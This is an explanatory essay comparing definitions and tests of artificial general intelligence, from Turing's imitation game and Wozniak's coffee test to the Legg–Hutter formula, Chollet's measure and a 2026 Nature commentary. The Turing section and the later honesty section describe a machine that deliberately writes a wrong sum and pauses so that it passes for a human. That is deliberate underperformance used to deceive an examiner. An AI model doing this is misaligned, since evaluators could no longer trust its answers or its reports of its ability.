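# Criteria for general intelligence: competence across an environment and truthful question answering

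## The two criteria and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do many different kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads number plates. Most definitions use human ability as the standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives a common, loose definition: an AI that can match human abilities at most tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is a little stricter, requiring the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Neither definition is enough on its own to determine whether a particular machine qualifies.

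Two concrete tests for general intelligence matter here. Under the household criterion, a robot counts as generally intelligent if it can do arbitrary household tasks in a home it has not seen. The truthful-answer criterion is for programs that only read and write, and such a program counts as generally intelligent if it understands the questions people ask it and answers them truthfully. A system can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, a chatbot without arms can't do household tasks even if it answers every question truthfully, and a robot that can clean any kitchen may be unable to hold a simple conversation.

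### Agents, environments and interfaces

An agent is a system that receives inputs and chooses outputs to pursue a goal. Its environment is everything its outputs act on and its inputs come from. A cleaning robot's environment includes the rooms, furniture and pets around it, and formal theories of intelligence also count the robot's own body. A chatbot's environment is the people typing to it and any files or programs they have connected. An agent's interface is the kinds of input and output it has, such as text in both directions for the chatbot, or cameras and arms for the robot.

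A system's interface limits which tasks it can attempt. A commenter under the forum post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* asked an early version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write household instructions for a silly father who does exactly what he reads. Its instructions for making a peanut butter sandwich were good, but its laundry instructions offered generalities about sorting clothes and never mentioned opening the washing machine. A later chatbot could correct that failure by writing better text, but no improvement in its instructions would enable it to do the laundry itself.

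*AGI is Here* also uses the example of a peanut butter sandwich, which its author can make but the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT cannot. It attributes their failure mostly to their "harnesses", the software and equipment around a model, and only partly to the models. Someone who agrees will want to judge an agent by environment-relative generality, meaning competence at nearly all the tasks that its own environment and interface allow. The most demanding alternative is universal generality, meaning competence across all possible environments, or at least all those that a computer could simulate. Many intermediate criteria are possible. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for instance, describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that any single number can capture it without arbitrary choices.

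The household criterion closely matches the idea of generality relative to an environment, since household tasks are more or less all the tasks a home allows. The truthful-answer criterion matches it less closely, because a text-only system can also draft a contract, plan a journey or write a program, and the criterion uses question answering as a proxy for all of these. That proxy may be fair, since one can turn a great many problems into questions.

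### A pass and a failure for each

Suppose someone carries a robot into a flat it has never seen and asks it to clear the dinner table. It passes this test if it finds the dishwasher, works out the latch, leaves the glass a guest is still drinking from, and opens cupboards until it learns where the plates go. It fails if it can do all of this in the kitchen where it was trained but can't open a sliding door in the new flat because it keeps pulling on it. Clearing one table isn't enough to meet the whole criterion. "Arbitrary" means that whoever runs the test picks the tasks, preferably after the builders have finished working on the robot.

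A question about drying shirts illustrates the truthful-answer criterion. If five wet shirts hung side by side in the sun dry in an hour, how long do ten shirts take on a longer line? A system passes this item if it answers that ten also take about an hour, provided they all get the same sun and air. It fails if it answers two hours, even if it shows its working in correct grammar and with correct multiplication. The answer is false because the system has treated a question about drying as one about proportions. The demand for understanding also rules out a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, which would never say anything false but which nobody would call intelligent.

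### Turing's game and the wrong sum

The text-only criterion goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth answering, so he replaced it with a party game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman, who are both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. Later versions of this imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, usually have a judge try to tell a computer from a human.

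Turing restricted the game to writing because he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Writing excludes looks, voice and manual skill, so respondents are judged only on what they can put into words. The truthful-answer criterion keeps this restriction.

The truthful-answer criterion counts a wrong answer as a failure, whereas Turing's imitation game can reward one. In the sample dialogue in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks the respondent to add 34957 to 70764. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person would get 105621 by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds. The pause and the error help the respondent in the imitation game, because an instant, correct reply would suggest a machine. Turing wrote elsewhere in the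 paper that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Conversely, a machine that always told the truth would lose the imitation game as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Both tests use text, but a machine passes Turing's by resembling a person and the other by being right. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes and criticises a plain modern statement of the truthful-answering criterion, which says that people would regard an entity as profoundly intelligent if it answered any question accurately, even if it never moved.

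### Coffee, a degree and a job

The household criterion goes back to a prediction by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. According to a footnote in *What is AGI?*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Wozniak predicted in a July 2007 interview with *PC World* that nobody would ever build a robot able to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into the coffee test, in which a robot goes into an average American house and has to work out which object is the coffee machine, what its buttons do and where the coffee is.

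The unfamiliar house matters most in this test because the robot has to search for what it needs and work out how to use it. A café machine already makes coffee at the press of a button, and a robot with a coffee maker built into its chest would satisfy the letter of Wozniak's remark without searching for anything or working anything out.

Still, the coffee test is a single task, and single tasks have a poor record as signs of general intelligence. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Chess programs went on to beat the best human players but could do nothing else. MIRI draws a similar lesson from Google's early driverless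 car, which relied on precise maps its builders had made in advance. A company could likewise catalogue every coffee machine on the American market, build a robot around the catalogue and pass the coffee test, even if the robot could not make a bed. The household criterion guards against this by requiring arbitrary tasks, but it is much harder to run.

Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test in 2012. A robot passes if it enrols at a human university, takes classes as human students do and gets its degree. This test has two advantages over the coffee test: the tasks vary over several years, and the university sets and marks them, so the robot's builders can't choose the exam. It also uses both interfaces, since a student has to write essays and find the laboratory.

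Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more demanding test in 2005. His employment test requires programs that can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. The programs need only be capable of automating these jobs, whether or not employers use them to do so, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Nilsson also wanted systems that could be taught jobs, so the test covers learning as much as existing skill.

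MIRI suggests that one could run such a test by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs, although many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. MIRI still leans towards Nilsson's test as a working definition, and says it seems harder than the college test, the coffee test and a version of Turing's test.

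A newer proposal combines Nilsson's test with Turing's. *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a computer gets the kind of experience a remote worker would get. It might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback as it goes. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The tasks are the kind Nilsson proposed, but the machine needs no body, only a remote worker's computer without a webcam.

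### Four things to fix

Each of these tests has to specify which tasks count, through which interface the agent does them, what score it needs, and whom it is compared with. In Turing's game, the tasks are whatever an interrogator can ask, the interface is written notes, the score is how often the interrogator decides wrongly, and the comparison is with a man playing the same part. The conditions that MIRI expected for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, change several of these parts. The program would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation, and interpret sound and pictures as well. The coffee test specifies the task and the interface, but not how many houses the robot must try or how many failures it may have, and it involves no human competitor.

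Changing one part of a criterion can change the verdict on the same machine. A commenter on *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed defining AGI as doing every computer task at the level of the median human with one month of training. A program that meets this standard may fail if the comparison is instead with the skilled worker of the Turing-AGI Test. So "as good as a human" means little without a human baseline, which is the measured score of specified people on the same test under stated conditions.

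In those terms, the two criteria look like this:

| | Household criterion | Truthful-answer criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Any ordinary household task, in a home new to the robot | Any question a person can put in writing |
| Through which interface | Cameras and other sensors, arms, some means of moving about, and instructions in words | Text in, text out |
| To what score | Task complete and nothing broken; the required success rate is usually left open | Question understood and nothing false in the answer; the permitted error rate is usually left open |
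| Compared with whom | Usually left open; a capable adult visiting the home is a natural choice | Usually left open; candidates run from an average adult to a specialist |

The top two rows are reasonably firm, but the bottom two leave many details unspecified. Much of the disagreement about whether a given system "passes" arises because people fill in those details differently without saying so. A robot that completes 80 per cent of its tasks might be impressive or dangerous, depending on what it does in the other 20 per cent and how well a human visitor would have done.

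### Truthful, honest and accurate

Scoring the truthful-answer criterion takes more care because it involves three distinct terms that people often confuse. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty means stating only what one believes. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

Turing's sum, whose correct total is 105721, shows how honesty, truthfulness and accuracy differ. A schoolboy who forgets to carry and writes 105621, believing it is right, is honest but not truthful. A machine that works out 105721 but writes 105621 to pass for a person is neither honest nor truthful. If the schoolboy still believes his wrong total but tries to mislead the teacher with a made-up number, and that number happens to be 105721, his answer is true but dishonest. A classmate who cannot do the sum and says so is honest and truthful but scores nothing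 for accuracy. A pupil who gets 93 of 100 such sums right has an accuracy of 93 per cent, whether the other seven were mistakes, lies or left blank.

Truthfulness is easier to test in a machine than honesty. An examiner can check truthfulness by comparing the machine's answer with the facts, but to check honesty, the examiner would also have to know whether the machine believes anything and, if so, what it believes.

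### Both demands in one definition

Some definitions of AGI require both robotic skill and correct answers. The blogger Philosophy Bear quotes one from the forecasting site Metaculus in *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don’t notice it*. Given suitable robotic hardware, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also score at least 75 per cent on every task in a large question-answering dataset and at least 90 per cent on average, pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, and solve a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview. A system could meet the question-answering condition and still answer up to a tenth of the questions falsely.

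Philosophy Bear objects that almost no human would pass the whole list. A similar objection applies to the two criteria if they are read strictly, since nobody can do every household task and nobody answers every question truthfully. If people are the standard example of general intelligence, a test that people fail must be measuring something else. However, one commenter under *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* takes the opposite view, that a definition is bad if most humans meet it.

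## Generality defined by performance across environments

General intelligence can be defined mathematically by how well an agent does across many environments, without using humans as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would apply equally to a fly, a dog, a person and a chatbot. They condensed many earlier definitions into one sentence, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula.

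### The formula term by term

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a similar rule that assigns a probability to each observation and reward the agent might receive next. Σ_μ means a sum over the infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate.

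V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. An agent that learns therefore collects more reward, so the formula needs no separate term for learning.

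Total reward needs a limit, because an agent that lived forever could otherwise collect an infinite amount. The usual solution is to make later rewards count for less, but then the discount rate can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent quickly settles on a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without an adjustable parameter, so they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

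K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas a long string of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. The reward from an environment with a ten-bit program is multiplied by 1/1,024, and the reward from one with an eleven-bit program by 1/2,048.

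Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets the mark, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for the definition. The argument does have a gap, because even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more when comparing two agents.

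Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The environment takes a long program to describe, but an agent can earn the maximum reward by doing nothing.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because chess is one environment of small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has yielded the best reward after each observation scores higher. It follows the table nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random, which lets it exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. It still fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none and sliding down gives a large one. It considers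 only the next reward, so it mostly rests. An agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs, and it scores higher on Υ.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score on this scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI exactly and nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine, although one could estimate Υ by testing the machine in a sample of randomly generated environments. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but one that is more a formal definition than an algorithm.

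### Goals and bodies as parts of the environment

The formula has no term for the agent's goal. The reward comes from the environment, so chess played to win and chess played to lose are two environments with the same board. Legg and Hutter concede that this is artificial, since the universe doesn't reward particular agents. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they include this system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

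The agent's body is also part of the environment, because the agent itself only receives and sends symbols, and whatever those symbols control is outside it. A household robot's environment therefore includes its cameras, motors and arm as well as the sink. Under this convention, if the wrist joint jams, the agent faces a new and harder environment but has not become less intelligent. Fitting a stronger arm likewise does not make the agent more intelligent.

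On this view, the same agent could be placed in either of two environments, one where it controls a robot in a house and one where it answers questions in text. The household criterion tests a sample of one family of environments, and the truthful-answer criterion tests a sample of another. Υ adds the results from both, using weights that determine how much each family counts.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

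Those weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which does not appear in the formula. A reference machine is a universal computer, able to run every possible program. K is defined only once someone has picked one, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. For example, built-in instructions for handling sentences will shorten the programs for a text environment, and built-in geometry will shorten those for a house.

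A simple example has three environments, called text, house and game, and two agents. Agent A does well in text and poorly in house, while agent B does the reverse. The rewards stay the same, and only the reference machine changes.

| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/8 |
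| House | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 + 0.5/16, which is about 0.269. B scores 0.3/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.5/16, or about 0.219, so A is the more intelligent agent. On machine 2, the text program is one bit longer and the house program one bit shorter. A now scores about 0.169 and B about 0.294.

Both agents earn the same in the game, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A beats B by 0.6 in text and loses to B by 0.8 in the house, so A leads only if text has more than four-thirds the weight of the house. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so the text program must be at least one bit shorter than the house program.

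A theorem limits the effect of changing machines. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator, so the change can lengthen a program by no more than the length of the translator. This hardly matters for long programs, but K is an exponent in Υ, so a fixed number of extra bits becomes a fixed factor in the weight, and in the example a factor of two was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that relative intelligence can change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple, but they had no proof of this and no agreed way to identify the simplest machine.

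### Leike and Hutter's result

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The paper studies universal priors, which give every computable environment a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Legg and Hutter's weights are one example. The proofs use a slightly wider class of environments and discount later rewards, but the measure is otherwise the same.

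One construction relies on a single environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 for ever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 for ever. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and all the others share the remaining 0.001. The result still qualifies as a universal prior because no environment has a weight of zero. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending entirely on its first action. If the action that leads to hell is the one AIXI takes first, this supposedly perfect agent scores close to zero.

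A second construction, the "dogmatic prior", changes the agent's prior instead of the test. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments until the agent departs from that policy, and then gives no reward ever again. If the prior makes the agent about 99 per cent sure that it is in this environment, departing from the policy is worth at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. The agent never discovers that departing would not end its rewards, because this environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and its experience therefore leaves it about 99 per cent sure.

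Leike and Hutter use these constructions to show that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the test uses another. They also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of reference machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has managed to define a natural universal machine, so it is hard to rule these machines out as unnatural, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Requiring short translators between machines doesn't help much either. For the 1 per cent threat above, programs for an ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged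 one. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the foolish policy. Even if both translators must be short, someone still has to choose the machine they are measured against.

The formula makes the idea of general performance precise, but it does not determine whether text or housework deserves more weight, and supporters of the two criteria are likely to disagree about that. The weights depend on the choice of reference machine, so anyone who uses the formula to prefer A to B has already settled the question by choosing the machine.

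### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, including the version for optimisation that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, imply that all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. If so, no algorithm can be generally better than another, and a general learner seems impossible.

A small case shows why the theorem holds. A program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another, so every guessing rule, whether "repeat the last digit", "switch from the last digit" or "always say 0", is right on exactly four of the eight possible strings.

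This relies on uniform averaging, which counts all eight strings equally. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each occur a quarter of the time, and that the other six strings share the remaining half equally. "Repeat the last digit" is then right two-thirds of the time and "switch" one-third. Repeating still does worse than switching on strings such as 010, but those are less common.

Legg and Hutter make the same point in defence of their measure, since its weighting, 2^(−K(μ)), is far from uniform. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues from physics that an artificial general intelligence only has to work in our universe, whose laws make it far from random. Doing badly in universes without that structure doesn't matter, because the system will never be in one.

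The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that handles any household task or answers nearly any question people ask. Homes share features such as gravity, hinges and people's habits, and people ask questions about the same world. This shared structure doesn't guarantee that anyone can build such a system. The theorem establishes that a learner has to favour some worlds over others, and that a claim of generality is incomplete unless it specifies a range of worlds.

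### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes that requirement part of the definition of AGI, so an agent can be one only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory.

Given those four things, Majumdar requires an agent to satisfy nine axioms. Under the five core axioms, the agent must succeed on a randomly drawn task with high probability, become competent at it after limited practice, and benefit on new tasks from experience with earlier ones. It must also usually manage two tasks in combination if it can manage each alone, and its performance must drop little when a task changes slightly. The other four require it to pursue high-level goals, use tools well, estimate its own success accurately and stay within constraints.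 Each axiom has thresholds, so the examiner also has to decide how much failure to allow.

The main conclusion, that no notion of AGI is independent of the task distribution, is right but follows almost directly from the definition. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, then compares a world containing only the first with a world containing only the second. This comparison is rather artificial, because the proof doesn't show that a one-task world could satisfy axioms such as transfer between tasks or a benefit from tools. The first axiom, success on a random task, does depend on the task distribution. For example, whether a robot that can wash dishes but can't iron meets this axiom depends on how many of the tasks are ironing.

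Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but the proof shows this only for changes that move more probability onto failed tasks than the failure rate the axiom tolerates. If the axiom allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a robot fails on 2 per cent, a change has to move more than three percentage points of probability onto tasks the robot fails before it stops counting as general. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its generality through an arbitrarily small change. A similar theorem about robustness has a plain error, because its last step needs 1 to be no greater than 1 minus the tolerated failure rate, which is true only if that rate is zero.

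The theorem on transfer gives an upper bound on the expected gap between an agent's scores on the tasks it practised and its scores on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound is lower when the agent practises more tasks or absorbs less information about the particular tasks it practised. A smaller gap makes the practice scores a better guide to performance on new tasks, so the theorem supports the opposite of Majumdar's reading, which is that an agent that absorbs little gives unreliable evidence of broad transfer. The theorem also doesn't limit how much an agent can transfer.

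Another result is that an agent's worst average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. This is correct, and it means that an agent with distribution-free competence would have to pass every task in the family. That is very hard for a large family. The theorem does not show that it is impossible, although Majumdar's corollary suggests it is.

Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. It is doubtful that the theorem applies here, because it covers unrestricted programs, including those that never stop, whereas Majumdar's agents have to work within a fixed budget. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, an examiner could run the agent on all of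 them. Even if the theorem does apply, it rules out only a program that can certify every agent, and an examiner could still test one particular robot.

A claim of general intelligence must specify both the tasks it covers and how often each one comes up. The household criterion, as usually stated, leaves out the frequencies.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Both of these definitions judge an agent by its performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected that developers can use enough built-in knowledge or training data to reach almost any level of skill at a given task while the system remains unable to do anything else. He proposed measuring instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows before it starts) and its experience (the practice it gets). The measure also takes into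 account the range of tasks and how far each differs from what the system has met before.

Two programs could reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, with the help of a library of openings that its programmers supplied. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent despite their equal skill. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives the first some credit, because a fast learner starts collecting reward sooner, but it does not penalize the second for using the library.

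The definitions disagree about a machine that has memorised all its answers. The philosopher Ned Block described a program that could pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent works inside, and that a table which succeeded in a huge range of environments would deserve its high score. Leike and Hutter prove that a table can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score if it stores AIXI's actions for enough of the early steps. Chollet's definition gives such a table no credit for its size, because all of its skill was there at the start.

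Chollet uses the same idea to explain why people who admired chess players were unimpressed by chess computers. Since nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would be useful for many other tasks. Their skill is therefore good evidence of general intelligence. A program's skill may instead come from its engineers, in which case it mostly reflects their intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is a "meta-task", one that involves acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

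To apply the definition, an examiner has to know what a system already knew, which is hard to establish for a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, deals with this by relying on an explicit list of priors meant to be close to those humans are born with. ARC-AGI-3 is a later benchmark in the same series. Chollet also accepts that performance alone is the right measure when people only want the task done. For example, someone who only needs a robot to wash the dishes in one particular kitchen can ignore how it learned to do so.

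### Universal and environment-relative generality

Υ measures universal generality, which may be the wrong goal for a machine that has to work on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of Earth will do better there than an agent like AIXI, which starts with none. People would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since it would have to learn about roads by trial and error. Google's self-driving system would drive better, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

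Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. This once seemed to be a compensating advantage, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal when the range includes all computable environments. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else, so a rival that does better elsewhere does worse there.

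Environment-relative generality avoids this problem because it counts only the tasks available to the agent in its own environment. It doesn't require a household robot to trade stocks or a chatbot to carry shopping. But this narrower standard also includes at least one case it should exclude.

A chess engine's environment consists of a board and an opponent, its only actions are moves, and its task is to win. The best engines do this better than any human, so they have environment-relative generality by the definition. Yet chess engines are a standard example of narrow AI, and they would score very low on Υ, as Deep Blue does. To be useful, the relative standard needs a condition on how rich the environment must be.

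### How rich an environment has to be

Competence in an environment does not show general intelligence just because the environment is large or has high Kolmogorov complexity. Chess has far more possible positions than any computer could list, yet a program can play it well without being generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter's environment that always gives full reward can be arbitrarily complex, and an agent could have perfect competence in it without doing anything.

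A better candidate is variety of goals. The engine does everything its environment allows only if winning is the sole task. Other possible tasks include losing as quickly as possible, finishing with both knights in the corners, and giving a beginner a close game. An ordinary engine would fail at most of these. Programmers could extend it to search for any final position the user describes, and it would then handle many such requests but still be limited to chess. A long list of goals is therefore not varied enough if the same method can achieve them all.

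Generality also depends on handling novelty. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Chollet's meta-task requires the same kind of adaptation over a much wider range.

An environment is rich enough if people can keep setting tasks in it that the agent's builders did not foresee, and if no specialised method handles nearly all of those tasks. A method is specialised if it stops working when the rules or surroundings change. Chess under fixed rules meets neither condition, and if the goals are adjustable, a specialised method can still handle nearly all the tasks. Finding out whether a method is specialised requires trying it under other rules or in other surroundings, so judging an agent's generality in its own environment depends partly on how it would do elsewhere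 and is not fully independent of judging its universal generality.

Household tasks can meet the condition, but not if they come from a fixed list. If the builders know that the test consists of loading a dishwasher and folding towels, they can engineer a solution to each, much as a company could catalogue every coffee machine before the coffee test. "Arbitrary" tasks in an unfamiliar home could include finding out why the fridge is leaking, packing a bag for a child who is going camping, or joining a card game after a guest has explained the rules, and a method for wiping tables wouldn't help with any of these.

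The result depends heavily on how often the examiner draws unusual tasks. If a dozen routine chores made up 95 per cent of what households ask for, the examiner drew tasks in proportion to demand, and the pass mark were 90 per cent, a robot that could do only those twelve chores well would qualify. To test generality, the examiner has to give unusual tasks more weight than they have in daily life. This departs from the ordinary meaning of a useful household robot, and the examiner has to choose the weights because no theorem determines them.

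Open-ended text meets the condition more easily because people can use it to describe other environments. They can give the rules of a newly invented game and ask for a move, give the grammar of a made-up language and ask for a translation, or ask which clauses of a contract contradict each other. A chess engine has no input through which anyone could pose these problems.

A text format alone doesn't guarantee that a test measures generality, since a table of a few hundred lines would pass a written quiz on capital cities. The truthful-answer criterion tests generality only if the examiner writes new questions after training has finished, and a system can't answer them by recalling the answer to a similar question.

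## Whether a text-only system can be generally intelligent

People can put almost any problem into words, but a system that handles the words may never have seen or touched the things they refer to. Some people think a generally intelligent system must be able to act in the physical world. Others require only that it has learned through its senses what its words refer to, even if it now does nothing but write.

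### Helen Keller and the range of text tasks

Philosophy Bear argued that a text-only system could be generally intelligent, and gave an imaginary system called Great Palm as an example. Great Palm combines the fluency of GPT-3 with the better question answering of PaLM-540B, two language models of the time, and can also keep learning from what it reads. Philosophy Bear claimed it would be an AGI because it could make a reasonable attempt at almost every task a person could do through a text console.

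One objection to calling Great Palm generally intelligent is that it can't draw, listen to music or tell an apple from a banana. Philosophy Bear answers that the deaf and blind American writer Helen Keller couldn't either, and she was certainly generally intelligent. But Keller could have told the fruits apart by touch, smell or taste. Philosophy Bear concedes that Keller had other senses and could find her way through a maze, whereas Great Palm could do so only if someone described the maze to it. A definition that required at least one sense would include Keller and exclude Great Palm, but Philosophy Bear rejects that requirement as arbitrary.

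Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Helen Keller was not born deaf or blind and that she had bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. He knows of no human born without any working sense, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Keller's case is therefore a counterexample to definitions that require sight or hearing, including the Metaculus one with its images and audio files, but it doesn't support the idea that a system with no senses at all could be generally intelligent.

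The argument from the range of text tasks doesn't depend on Keller. Philosophy Bear proposes judging a task by its content, whatever sense it arrives through, so a system could analyse music from written notation. But whoever converts a task into text may do part of it. A person who reports that the second turning on the right is a dead end has already explored the maze, and a person who writes down a tune has already done the listening. The conversion is fair if it is mechanical, as when a program lists the brightness of every point in a picture of an apple and the system has to find the apple.

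Philosophy Bear considers success at text tasks sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence, since most humans who ever lived were illiterate. One commenter doubted that such success was sufficient, because a system that only responds to prompts never decides what to do next. Another thought general intelligence might not require continuous learning, since someone with amnesia is probably still generally intelligent.

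### The *Nature* commentary and its critics

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. The four, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they say general intelligence does not require perfect performance, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking or abilities beyond those of humans. They look for competence across many domains and depth within each. They sort possible evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best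 models have reached the first two.

None of these tiers involves a body. Chen and colleagues explain why in a passage quoted by Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous. They call the demand for embodiment a human-centred bias that people seem to apply only to AI. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to them by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat or a motionless being that answered every question accurately. Their real-life example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that general intelligence is separable from motor abilities.

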